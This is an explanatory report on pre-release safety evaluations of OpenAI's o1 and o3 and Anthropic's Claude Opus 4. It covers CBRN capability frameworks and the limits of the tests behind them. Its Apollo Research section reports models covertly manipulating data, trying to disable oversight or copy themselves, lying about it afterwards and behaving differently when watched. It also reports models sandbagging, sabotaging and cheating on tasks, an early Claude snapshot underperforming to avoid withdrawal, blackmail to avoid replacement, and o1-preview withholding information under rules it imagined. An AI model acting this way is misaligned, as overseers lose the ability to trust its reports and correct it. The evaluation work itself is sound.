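# Safety evaluations and release decisions for OpenAI o1, o3, Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent

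## How AI companies decide whether a model is safe to release

OpenAI o1, OpenAI o3, Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent are artificial intelligence systems that two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, released between September 2024 and July 2025. All four rest on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous quantities of text to produce text. Before each release, the company tested whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or cause other large-scale harm. The company compared the results with written limits it had set beforehand, and its own executives judged whether the model had reached them. It also published a system card, a document that reports the tests and the decision.

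### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought, working through the problem in words, before it answers, whereas most earlier language models began their answer immediately. OpenAI obtained this behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes improving such a model by doing more reinforcement learning or by giving it more time to think about each question.

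On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. o1's score rose to 83% when OpenAI drew 64 answers for each problem and took the most common one, and to 93% when it drew 1,000 and used a separate scoring program to choose among them. What o1 could do therefore depended partly on how much computing the testers used, which makes it hard to express a model's danger as a single number.

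OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, and the full o1 on 5 December. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2024) said it was resetting its numbering to 1 because it regarded the new models as a new level of capability. The preview could not yet browse the web or accept files, but it ranked second of 71 models at its release on a general index of capability, according to the *o1-preview* page of Epoch AI, a research organisation. By 2026 it ranked 151st of 247.

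### The steps of a capability framework

OpenAI and Anthropic each decide whether to release a model using a capability framework, a set of rules that ties precautions to what the model can do. The company names a danger, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that danger calls for stronger protection. Testers then evaluate the model and compare the results with the threshold. The company releases the model with ordinary precautions if it falls below the threshold, and otherwise waits until safeguards strong enough for the danger are in place.

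The frameworks also cover when to test. OpenAI committed to repeating its evaluations whenever a model's effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of the training method. Anthropic required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in technique.

### OpenAI's four ratings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), in force when o1 came out, tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act, gather resources and carry out AI research without supervision. OpenAI gave each model one of four ratings in each category. It defined the CBRN ratings as follows:

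| Rating | What the model does | What the rules allow at this rating |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Gives information "with comparable utility to existing resources" such as textbooks and search engines | Release |
| Medium | Gives "meaningfully improved assistance that increases ability for existing experts" in relevant fields "to be able to create a known CBRN threat" | Release |
| High | "Enables an expert to develop a novel threat vector", or gives "meaningfully improved assistance that enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field" to create a CBRN threat | Further development, but no release |
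| Critical | Enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", helps "anyone" create a known threat, or, with the right equipment attached, makes one "without human intervention" | Neither, until safeguards lower the rating |

The right-hand column applies to the model with its safeguards in place. OpenAI planned to rate every model twice, once without safeguards and once with them. The first rating determined how well the company had to guard the model against theft, and the second determined whether the company could release it. OpenAI could therefore release a model that was High without safeguards if the safeguards brought its rating down to Medium. The framework mentions restricting access to trusted parties as one possible way to do this.

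Most of the disputes over these models concern the line between Medium and High, which differ mainly in who gets the help. OpenAI reasoned that the risk from experts is limited because they already have the knowledge and have reputations to lose, whereas giving the same help to someone with an introductory undergraduate biology course is "a major increase in accessibility". However, the definitions don't specify, with a number or otherwise, how much help counts as "meaningfully improved", and OpenAI itself called the thresholds speculative in the framework. In April 2025 the company cut the scale to two levels, High and Critical, and explained the change in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

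### Anthropic's safety levels

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025 and governed the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has since replaced it. The 2025 policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to grade the protections around a model rather than the model itself. Each level had a deployment standard, which guarded against misuse by users, and a security standard, which guarded against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. ASL-2 was the default, and ASL-3 added stronger protections against misuse and against theft by non-state attackers.

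Anthropic requires ASL-3 for a model that reaches its CBRN-3 threshold, which is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (an undergraduate science degree, for example) to "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons". An appendix to the same policy instead describes the threshold as help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. Under the appendix's wording, significant help with one stage would be enough, whereas the first wording requires a model to help a novice both get a weapon and deploy it.

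The appendix also defines a model's uplift as the difference between what would-be attackers could achieve with full access to the model and what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic assumes that the attackers have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. Because the baseline stays in 2023, improvements in other companies' models do not reduce the uplift. The next threshold, CBRN-4, is the ability to "substantially uplift CBRN development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs". It would require ASL-4 protections, which Anthropic had not yet specified.

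CBRN-3 and the second half of OpenAI's definition of High describe much the same person, someone with a little scientific training and bad intentions. The two frameworks differ in how they handle uncertainty. To keep a model at ASL-2, Anthropic had to make a positive case that it was far enough below the threshold. That meant mapping the likely routes to harm, running tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, trying as hard as a realistic attacker would to get useful results, and forecasting how much scores might rise before the next round of tests. If the company could not make that case, its policy was to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", which required more safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that there might be a substantial period when its models were not demonstrably close to the threshold but it could not rule out the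 danger. OpenAI's 2023 framework had no equivalent default. Its reviewers decided from the evidence whether the model had reached a level or would soon, so ambiguous results were left to their judgment.

### Who makes the decision

At OpenAI, a Preparedness team runs the evaluations and reports to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of staff from across the company appointed by the leadership. The group recommends a rating and a course of action. The chief executive or a designated person makes the decision, which the board of directors can reverse. The 2023 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also says that the leadership may act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Under the revised version, the group still recommends, the leadership still approves or rejects, and a committee of the board provides oversight.

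Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes a release process that includes internal criticism. The Frontier Red Team tests the model and writes a capability report, which the Alignment Stress Testing team reviews and criticises. The report and the written review go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and those two decide whether to release the model. If they decide to release it, they must first share that decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the policy requires the company to consult on changes to its rules.

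Neither company's framework required outside approval to release a model. OpenAI promised independent audits of its evaluations, and Anthropic promised a roughly annual outside review, but only of whether it had followed its own procedures.

### Why a test score is only a lower bound

When a model completes a task in a test, the testers know that it can do at least that much, so the score is a lower bound on its ability. To justify releasing the model, the company needs an upper bound, meaning some assurance that nobody will get much more out of the model than the testers did.

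A model can be far more capable than its test results suggest. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from computer security. In the first published results of a hacking benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one common type of software flaw. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. It then exploited 71% on a first attempt, and all of them when given several attempts. Testers call the effort to draw out a model's full ability elicitation, and they can't tell from a low score alone whether the model is weak or the elicitation was poor. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in the system card for o1 (OpenAI, 2024), which described the company's evaluations as "a lower bound for potential risks" because more prompting, further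 training or longer runs might bring out behaviour that the tests had missed.

Barnett and Thiergart go further, arguing that no amount of testing can establish an upper bound on a model's abilities with present methods, because there is no principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. Their argument leaves some room where the danger is human misuse, because there the company only has to get more out of the model than an attacker could. It can fine-tune the model, giving it a little extra training on the skill in question. It can also test a helpful-only model, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests, so that nobody mistakes a refusal for an inability. An attacker normally has neither option. The company loses much of this advantage if someone steals the weights, so a claim about what users can extract from a model depends on the company's security as well as on its tests.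 Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 missed important routes to harm or drew out too little of what models could do.

### Ruling out a dangerous capability

Companies try to turn a low score into an upper bound on a model's ability by choosing a test that is easier than the real task and showing that the model clearly fails it. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls this an inability argument and lists its conditions. Experts must have found the important ways of causing harm and designed proxy tasks that any model capable of the harm could do. The model must fail those tasks even after fine-tuning, and fine-tuning must reliably bring out the ability if the model has it. The argument must also still hold after release, whatever the model learns and however people change it.

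Suppose, for example, that a company wants to show that its model cannot talk an untrained passenger through landing a small aircraft. It writes 100 multiple-choice questions, each of which describes a cockpit and asks which of four actions would be a mistake. Qualified pilots get 85 right, and random guessing would get about 25. The test is easier than the real task, because anyone who can guide a passenger through a landing should be able to spot such mistakes on paper with time to think. If the model scores 31, and only 34 after testers remove its refusals, let it search flight manuals and fine-tune it on similar questions, the company has a fair argument that the model cannot guide a landing.

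If the model scores 83, the company can no longer argue from the test that the model cannot land an aircraft. The score doesn't show that the model can land one either, since a written exam is very different from handling a gusty approach by radio. The test can also be too hard to be useful. If the questions had covered aerodynamic theory that working pilots never use, even a score of 31 would not have been evidence about landings.

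Anthropic calls tests of this kind rule-out evaluations. Rule-in evaluations aim to show that a model has crossed a threshold. They set a higher bar and are much harder to run, because they usually need trials with human participants. For one set of virology tasks, the company decided in advance that a score below 50% would rule the capability out, a score above 80% would count as evidence for it, and anything between would call for further evaluation. As models improve, they pass the easy tests, and the decision then depends on the slow and expensive ones. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) acknowledges that as models approach a threshold "it takes longer to determine their status".

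### Five questions for each release

1. Which version of the model did the testers have? A checkpoint is a saved version from some point in training, and it may differ in ability from the one the public receives. OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability tests of o1 on a near-final checkpoint and judged that the results still applied, because the later changes were small. Anthropic tested several checkpoints of Claude Opus 4, with and without safety training, and gave its decision-makers the scores from all of them. On one virology task the finished model did better than the helpful-only version, so removing the refusals does not always reveal the most a model can do.

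2. For how long? METR, a nonprofit that tests models for catastrophic risks, had an earlier checkpoint of o1. With basic scaffolding the model did worse than a rival already on the market. After METR had adapted the scaffolding, it performed about as well as people who had two hours for each task. METR still put some 70% of the observed failures down to likely spurious causes, such as misuse of the tools provided, and did not consider its result a good upper bound.

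3. By whom? A company's own staff have the deepest access, and they work for the firm that wants to release the model. Outsiders are more independent but often see less: METR did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training. Government institutes in the United States and Britain also tested a version of o1 before its release, and OpenAI did not include their results in its system card.

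4. Against what standard of proof? The company may have had to show that the danger was absent, or it may have gone ahead because its tests had not shown that the danger was present.

5. With what safeguards in place? The public meets a model surrounded by refusal training, filters and monitoring, and these need tests of their own, above all against universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably defeat a model's safeguards across many questions.

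## OpenAI o1 and its Medium rating for chemical and biological risk

OpenAI rated o1-preview Medium for CBRN weapons when it released the model in September 2024, and gave the full o1 the same rating in December. It had rated GPT-4o Low in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published a month before o1-preview came out.

OpenAI could release a Medium model as freely as a Low one, so it mainly needed to show that o1 was below High, meaning that o1 did not give meaningful help to people with only basic scientific training.

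OpenAI wrote in its *o1 system card* of September 2024 that the preview could help experts with "the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat", and that this ability might be an early sign of what was coming. The September tests covered only biology, which OpenAI regarded as the area of catastrophic risk with the lowest barriers to entry. By December OpenAI had added some chemical, radiological and nuclear tests. It rated radiological and nuclear risk Low, so the overall Medium rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk came from the chemical and biological part.

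### Why GPT-4o was Low and o1 was Medium

OpenAI had tested whether GPT-4o helped people answer questions about creating a biological threat. It wrote the long questions with Gryphon Scientific, a firm that had worked with dangerous pathogens for national security purposes, and covered five stages, from the first idea to release. It then randomly assigned experts and novices to answer them with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a research version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse. Judging by OpenAI's chart, novices passed about 20–30% of the time with the internet alone and about 50–70% of the time with GPT-4o's help.

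That is a large gain for a model rated Low. OpenAI's 2023 framework gave examples of results that would support a Low rating. One was a trial in which undergraduates who had studied some biology did no better with a model and a search engine than with a search engine alone. The example was only illustrative, and writing a good answer is much easier than building a weapon. Still, GPT-4o's Low rating cannot have meant that the model didn't help novices write better answers.

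OpenAI changed the design for o1. Biologists with PhDs read pairs of answers to the long questions, one from a model and one from a human expert, and chose the better one. Neither of the two o1 cards reports a trial with novices. OpenAI drew each human answer at random from the three best that experts with internet access had written during the GPT-4o trial, and adjusted the formatting so that style would not reveal which answer was the model's. It collected 5,575 comparisons from 44 evaluators in September and thousands more from 46 evaluators in December. The table shows how often the evaluators preferred the model's answer. All three models were helpful-only versions, which OpenAI calls "pre-mitigation".

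| Evaluators judged | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.5% | 72.4% | 75% |
| Ease of understanding | 61.2% | 69.5% | 69% |
| Ease of execution in a laboratory | 54.1% | 74.3% | 80% |

A score of 50% means the evaluators liked the model's and the expert's answers equally, so GPT-4o was already about as good as a strong expert with the internet. o1 was clearly better. Nobody carried out the procedures, so the last row shows how easy they looked to an experienced reader.

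OpenAI also let six biology experts use o1 for a week while they answered the same kind of question. All six said it sped up their searches and was significantly useful beyond the internet, and two said it gave them significant help with information they would not have found online. They also found that it made up details. These are only six opinions with no comparison group, but the result closely fits the definition of Medium because o1 helped people who were already experts.

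Another exercise tested the other route to a High rating, which is helping an expert to develop a new kind of threat. Biosecurity and chemistry experts from Signature Science, a company that does national security work, designed scenarios to see whether the pre-mitigation o1 could help. They rated 22 of the 34 scenarios Medium and the other 12 Low. The model was good at summarising published work, but the experts did not find that it helped significantly, beyond existing resources, with designs that were both new and feasible. This was the only one of the main tests to draw on chemists, so there is much less evidence behind the chemical half of the rating than the biological half.

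OpenAI's tests of o1 as an agent, using a computer on its own, are harder to interpret. OpenAI gave the model tasks that a laboratory assistant might do, such as finding a published genome sequence or ordering DNA. o1 found the sequence in 83% of runs but never completed the order. GPT-4 Turbo, an older and generally weaker model, completed the order every time when it had a web browser. OpenAI concluded that models could not yet automate such work. But because GPT-4 Turbo succeeded, o1's failure may well have come from a refusal or an unsuitable tool, and it is weak evidence about what o1 could do without those obstacles.

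### The Low rating for radiological and nuclear weapons

A senior member of OpenAI's national security team recruited nine radiological and nuclear specialists to question a version of o1 that had not been trained to refuse. OpenAI first taught them its four ratings and used a 20-question quiz to check that they understood them. In the final ratings, 32 of their 42 conversations were Low and 10 were Medium. Four had first been rated High, but other experts reviewed them and lowered the ratings to Low or Medium.

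Although ten of the 42 conversations were rated Medium, OpenAI rated o1 Low here because the safety-trained model refused every prompt that had led to a Medium or High conversation. OpenAI was stricter about chemistry and biology, where it gave the safety-trained model the same Medium rating as the version without safety training "to err on the side of caution", even though the safety-trained model consistently refused questions about some stages of the work.

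A rating that depends on a model's refusals is reliable only if those refusals are hard to get around. OpenAI reported that outside testers used automated attacks to try to turn o1-preview's refusals into useful answers, and that the model resisted 44% of the time. Those attacks were not specifically about nuclear material, and the full o1 may have done better. But OpenAI did not describe any attempt by the nine specialists to get around a refusal.

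OpenAI also disclosed that it could not assess some steps in weapons development because it used no classified information. It wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would need the US Department of Energy's involvement. In the two multiple-choice tests OpenAI ran, o1 scored 70% on 87 expert-level questions and beat GPT-4o by 20 points on 222 questions about nuclear engineering. One nuclear engineer at MIT, Jake Hecla, wrote both sets of questions, and OpenAI gave no human score for comparison.

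### Can a model make up for missing laboratory skill?

OpenAI gave the same one-sentence reason in both cards for not rating o1 High. It wrote that non-experts could not use the models to create a biological threat because doing so "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

Much of what a biologist knows never gets into a written protocol, such as how a healthy culture looks or which step tends to fail without any visible sign. People learn these things by working next to someone who already knows them, and a program that produces text cannot do hands-on lab work.

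However, the High rating requires "meaningfully improved assistance", which a model can give without replacing anyone's skills, just as a good supervisor can help without touching the equipment. If a novice can describe a failed experiment and get back the likely cause, the novice may learn the missing skill much faster. The strength of OpenAI's statement therefore depends on the evidence that o1 was poor at coaching people through laboratory work.

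The direct way to test whether a model helps novices with laboratory work is to have some attempt it with the model and others without. When OpenAI released o1-preview, it was developing "full wet lab evaluations" with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, but had no results to report. It used written questions as "an early indicator" instead. None of the biological tests it listed for the full o1 three months later took place in a laboratory either.

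### The three written tests of September

OpenAI used three multiple-choice tests in place of laboratory work. To rule out a High rating, each test had to be easier than coaching a real novice, and o1-preview had to fail it clearly. An early criticism of the September system card checked the tests against these two conditions and found a clear gap between the model and human experts on only one test.

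| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 57% | 75% near-final, 81% final | about 79% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 67% | 69% near-final | 57% median, 80% consensus |
| Cloning Scenarios | 39% | 39% near-final | about 60% |

The near-final scores are for the version without safety training. OpenAI gave a final score only for ProtocolQA. For every model, it scored the most common answer from 32 attempts.

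**ProtocolQA** has 108 questions, each describing a common laboratory procedure with a deliberate mistake that the test-taker must say how to fix. FutureHouse, the research organisation that built the test, found that experts with internet access scored about 79%. The test is probably easier than real coaching, because the right answer is among the choices given, so a clear failure would have been good evidence that o1-preview could not coach a novice. The final o1-preview scored 81%. OpenAI reported this score in the system card but left out the experts' score, so readers of the card would not have known that the model had caught up with the experts.

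**The tacit knowledge test**, which OpenAI made with Gryphon Scientific, covers details that people outside the field would not know and problems familiar only to those who have tried a procedure themselves. OpenAI wrote that o1-preview "non-trivially" outperformed GPT-4o, though the difference was about two points, and GPT-4o had scored 69% in August under slightly different scoring. OpenAI published no human score in September, so outsiders could not tell whether 69% was a pass or a failure. In December it reported that the median expert scored 57% and the experts' consensus answers scored 80%. The result for o1-preview was not a clear failure, since it was better than a typical expert's score but worse than the consensus score.

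o1-preview did score below experts on **Cloning Scenarios**, a set of 33 questions that describe long sequences of steps for cutting and joining pieces of DNA. Experts need 10 to 60 minutes and specialised software for each question, and get about 60% right. o1-preview got 39%, roughly halfway between the experts' score and the 20% or so expected from guessing.

But Cloning Scenarios is a poor test for ruling anything out, because it may well be harder than the task that matters. FutureHouse wrote it to test whether models could help professional biologists with new research. Some biological threats involve no molecular cloning, and tracking DNA fragments on paper has little to do with fixing a failed experiment in the lab, so a model could fail the test and still be a useful coach. The test also has only 33 questions, each worth about three percentage points. Four of the five model versions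 that OpenAI tested got exactly 13 right, which is a little suspicious.

The experts also had the advantage of DNA software, which o1-preview lacked. When the American and British governments' AI Safety Institutes tested the full o1 before its release, the American team gave it a programming environment with packages for handling DNA sequences (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The tools alone made little difference on Cloning Scenarios. But when the team ran the model 20 times on each question and took its most common answer, o1 matched the human experts, closing the one clear gap within three months.

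The same testers found o1 below the experts on ProtocolQA, where OpenAI had reported 81% for the preview. Scoring probably explains some of the gap, because the American institute's main figures did not pool repeated answers as OpenAI's did. The testers also had an early version that made mistakes in using tools and formatting its output. A version better suited to tools might have scored higher on many of the tests, according to *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American institute's parent body. The institutes shared their initial findings with OpenAI before the release, but the British one did not publish its biological results. The American institute was uncertain what its results meant for real-world risk and said studies of people doing practical laboratory work would be a better guide.

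### The new tests of December

OpenAI did not report the full o1's results on the multiple-choice version of either FutureHouse test. It rewrote ProtocolQA to make the model write its own answers, which is harder and closer to real use, and hired 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience to set a human baseline. The median scientist scored 42%, and the scientists' consensus answers scored 57%. OpenAI found that o1 beat GPT-4o by about 6 to 8 points, depending on the version, but scored below both human figures.

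This is the best evidence in either card that o1 was not High, but it isn't conclusive because the human standard is demanding. A tutor who knows less than the median scientist can still help a beginner a great deal, and the High rating is about beginners. Settling the question would require measuring how much novices improve with o1. OpenAI had measured something similar for GPT-4o but did not report such a measurement for o1.

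The other new tests are less reassuring. Experts, who were graduate students, averaged 38.4% on BioLP-bench, a published test that also involves finding errors in laboratory protocols. The two versions of o1 scored only slightly lower, at 33–34%, and o1-preview scored 36%. BioLP-bench and ProtocolQA may not measure the same skill, however. GPT-4o was only slightly ahead of an early version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the multiple-choice ProtocolQA, with 53% against 48%, but it scored 17% against 7% on BioLP-bench.

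OpenAI also tested o1 on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, some with images, from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. o1 scored 59%, 18 points more than GPT-4o. OpenAI gave no expert score, so the result shows a large improvement over GPT-4o but not how o1 compared with experts. On 50 open-ended questions drawn from working scientists' experience, o1 beat GPT-4o by at least 11 points, and OpenAI again gave no human score.

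OpenAI said that each test has an "indicator" that links results to a likely rating, and that its Safety Advisory Group looks more closely when a model gets near one. OpenAI published o1's scores on the biological tests but not the cut-offs, so outsiders cannot work out what scores would have led it to rate o1 High.

### Which version of o1 did OpenAI test?

OpenAI got all of its CBRN results for o1 from a near-final checkpoint and released a later version to the public. A week after the release, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024) that OpenAI had not properly tested the model it was selling. He had noticed that o1 scored below o1-preview on several of OpenAI's tests, which did not match users' experience with the two models.

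An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon had publicly confirmed part of this. Roon wrote that the company had run the preparedness evaluations on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions, and that the released o1 was "better than the preview in every meaningful way". Roon attributed the mismatch to the pace of progress, which meant OpenAI had to write these cards more often, and added that the evaluations were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous, more than to show off what it could do. That is a strange defence, because testing a weaker checkpoint for that purpose can only make the released model look less dangerous than it is.

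Mowshowitz sent OpenAI a draft and asked which results applied to the released model. Two days later he had received no substantive answer. He also complained that OpenAI had not said in the card that its results were out of date. In the version of the card now on its website, OpenAI names the two checkpoints and specifies which tests used each one. Mowshowitz had assumed that the refusal tests used the old checkpoint too, but OpenAI states that it ran them on the version it released on 5 December.

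OpenAI's defence in the card is that the later changes were "incremental post-training improvements" to the same underlying model, and that they only made it better at following formats and instructions.

OpenAI's own accounts give two reasons to think such changes can affect test results. In September, the company said the final o1-preview showed "slight further improvements" over the near-final version. On ProtocolQA, the safety-trained model's score had risen from 73% to 81%, moving it from below the human experts to above them. In December, OpenAI attributed the tested o1's lower hacking scores largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions, and it went on to improve o1's instruction following before release.

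Eight points alone would probably not have raised o1's rating to High. Mowshowitz, who harshly criticized the whole affair, thought o1 might belong at Medium in more categories but said he would be surprised if it were High. The choice of checkpoint matters more where results were close. On BioLP-bench, o1 scored about five points below the experts, and an improvement like the preview's would have put it ahead of them.

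OpenAI also launched o1 pro, a more expensive version that uses more computing power on each question, but the card gives no separate results for it. This omission matters because o1 matched experts on Cloning Scenarios when it had 20 attempts.

### What the Medium rating required

The Medium rating for o1 required very little of OpenAI. OpenAI had to strengthen security and hold back a release only if a model was rated High or if it forecast that the model would reach High. Whatever the rating, OpenAI still had to keep testing, keep its scorecard up to date, and have the Preparedness team report every month to the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership and the board.

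OpenAI had also promised to forecast how risks would develop, so that it could prepare safeguards in time. Forecasts mattered for o1-preview because OpenAI itself described the model as a possible early sign of greater risks. Anthropic had earlier estimated a 30% chance that its Claude 3 model would reach the warning level on at least one of its hard CBRN tests within three months, as people learned to get more out of it. OpenAI published no comparable estimate with o1-preview.

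OpenAI took precautions that the rating did not require. It filtered material that could help with CBRN weapons out of the training data, trained o1 to reason about OpenAI's written safety policies before answering, and increased its monitoring for CBRN misuse. Mowshowitz thought these measures were marginally useful but not decisive, since a determined user can open a new account after a ban. Because the measures were voluntary, OpenAI did not have to show that they worked well enough to justify the release, which it would have had to do for a model rated High.

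OpenAI also rated its next reasoning model, o3-mini, Medium for CBRN. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) reports the same rating for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports.

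## Apollo Research's tests for scheming in o1, o3 and Claude Opus 4

Before OpenAI released o1, Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for deception, tested the model for scheming. Apollo defines scheming as an AI covertly pursuing goals that differ from those of its developers or users. OpenAI's weapons tests measured what a person could do with o1's help, but scheming could be dangerous even without a malicious user.

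Apollo gave the model a goal and a task to do on its own. During the task, the model found clear evidence that its developers or users wanted something else. It could switch to the goal they intended, pursue the goal Apollo gave it openly, or do so secretly, which is scheming. In the main tests, Apollo also told the model to pursue its goal strongly.

### How often o1 schemed

OpenAI published Apollo's results in the system card for the full o1:

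| What the model did | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o1 without the strong instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertly manipulated data | 0% | 26% | 19% | 6% |
| Tried to disable oversight | 0% | 4% | 5% | 1% or less |
| Tried to copy itself elsewhere | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0% |

o1-preview manipulated data more often than the full o1 did. o1 rarely acted against oversight, but it almost never owned up to what it had done. When Apollo questioned it afterwards, o1 denied the action or made up an explanation 99% of the time.

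In 37% of scenarios, o1 followed its developers' goal when the setting suggested an evaluation and switched to its own goal when the setting suggested real use with little oversight. A model that does this will look safer in tests than it is.

Apollo could not read o1's hidden chain of thought, so it relied on short summaries from the model itself. It therefore had good evidence of what o1 did but weaker evidence of why. Like the weapons tests, Apollo's tests used a near-final checkpoint of o1.

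### Being able to scheme and being inclined to

A model is able to scheme if it can notice that its goal conflicts with its developers' goal, work out that concealment would help, and carry out the deception. One clear success proves this ability. A model is inclined to scheme if it does this in real use. Inclination is a frequency, so a rate means little without a description of the situations it covers.

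Apollo's tests established that o1 could scheme, at least in a basic form. They are much weaker evidence of its inclination to scheme, because Apollo had built every scenario so that scheming was the best way to reach the goal. OpenAI cautioned that such scenarios do not necessarily represent typical use. GPT-4o's zeros could mean that it was unable to scheme or that it was able to but didn't.

The strong instruction to put the goal above everything else further limits what can be concluded from the results. They show that a model can scheme, but not how often it would do so under ordinary instructions. When Apollo dropped the strong instruction, o1's rate of data manipulation fell by about two-thirds, from 19% to 6%.

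Still, the instruction does not excuse all of o1's behavior. Apollo told o1 to pursue a goal but did not tell it to lie, and o1 could have pursued the goal openly. The remaining 6% is also hard to attribute to emphasis. Businesses may well give their AI agents forceful instructions, so the condition is not as artificial as it might seem.

OpenAI itself tested for deception in more ordinary use by running about 100,000 artificial user requests through o1-preview and having GPT-4o check the answers and the reasoning. GPT-4o flagged 0.17% of them as deceptive. In about half of these, o1-preview had imagined a rule and withheld information to comply with it. In about a quarter, it had knowingly made something up, usually references it had no means of checking. OpenAI found no case in which the model deceived a user for any purpose other than satisfying the request.

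This is fairly reassuring about the model's inclination to deceive. But GPT-4o, the monitor, was 92% accurate on a small set of examples, so it is unclear how much deception it missed. The requests also did not come from real users.

### Why Apollo thought a catastrophe unlikely

Apollo believed that o1's scheming was unlikely to lead to a catastrophe because o1 did not seem good enough at acting on its own, not because of the low rates in the table. OpenAI described this as Apollo's subjective view and added that the tests "were not designed to directly assess this risk".

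To do catastrophic damage, a scheming model would have to carry out a long and difficult plan without anyone noticing. Apollo tested whether o1 would deceive only in short, contained tasks. Its reassurance therefore depended on other groups' evidence about longer plans, from tests such as METR's, which gave no good upper bound on what o1 could do.

Apollo recommended monitoring models' reasoning for scheming when they act as agents in high-stakes settings, such as automated AI research. It wanted to understand the current risk and have the monitoring ready for more capable models. OpenAI called such monitoring an ongoing area of research with open problems.

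### o3's lower scores

In its April 2025 system card for o3, OpenAI reported that o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, scored lower than o1 on Apollo's scheming tests. OpenAI did not give the rates, so the size of the improvement is not clear from the card. Since o3 was generally more capable than o1, its lower score suggests that scheming does not simply rise with ability.

Apollo still found that both models sometimes deceived their developers and users, including in tasks that resembled everyday work. The models would sabotage a task, or deliberately do badly on an evaluation, when this served their goal and they could plausibly deny it. METR also caught o3 cheating on some of its tasks.

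OpenAI was more careful this time to separate ability from inclination. In one group of tests, Apollo told o3 to sabotage another AI model. OpenAI wrote that the results showed how well o3 could do this if it already had such a goal, not whether it would adopt one. Apollo again thought catastrophic harm from scheming was unlikely. OpenAI warned that models might cause smaller harms if nobody monitored them properly, such as misleading a programmer about their own mistakes and leaving faulty code in place.

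### The early version of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, partly to find blind spots in its own assessment. In a summary that Anthropic included in the system card, Apollo wrote that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied and was "much more proactive" than past models in trying to undermine its developers. Apollo also found that the snapshot could deliberately underperform when it discovered that a high score would lead Anthropic to withdraw it.

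The snapshot was more inclined to scheme than its predecessors, but it was worse than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI models, and its attempts to undermine its developers would probably not have worked in practice. Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but found its rates of deception so high that it advised Anthropic not to deploy the model "either internally or externally".

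Anthropic had seen much the same behaviour in its own tests. It attributed most of this behaviour to a fault in the snapshot, which far too readily followed harmful instructions in a system prompt (the standing instructions a business gives a model before anyone uses it). Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used a typical prompt for a helpful assistant. Anthropic also pointed to artificial details in the scenarios, which made the absolute level of risk uncertain.

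That criticism applies to the rates themselves but barely to the comparison with other models. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, behaved far better in similar tests, and Anthropic called the increase in the rates since then "highly concerning".

Anthropic then changed the training over several rounds, which included restoring a relevant dataset it had accidentally left out. It concluded that it had largely fixed the excessive obedience and that the finished model was about as cautious as earlier ones.

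But Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the finished Claude Opus 4. It inferred from its own tests, some of which used similar scenarios, that the model would now behave roughly like models already in use. Rerunning Apollo's tests would have checked this directly. If obedience to bad instructions had caused most of the scheming, the repaired model should have scored close to Sonnet 3.7.

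In its own extensive tests, Anthropic found little evidence of systematic deception or hidden goals in any version of Claude Opus 4. It described extreme actions by the finished model as rare and difficult to elicit, although more common than in earlier models. Yet the finished model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs of one test, which Anthropic had designed to leave the model no milder way to avoid replacement. The two findings are compatible because the rate of such actions depends heavily on the situation, but either one alone would give a very misleading idea of the model.

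### What weight the findings had

Neither company's rating depended on Apollo's findings. OpenAI's overall Medium rating for o1 came from CBRN weapons and persuasion, and scheming was not one of the four categories in its framework. The revised framework it used for o3 had three categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model could therefore have schemed in all of Apollo's tests without reaching a threshold for that reason.

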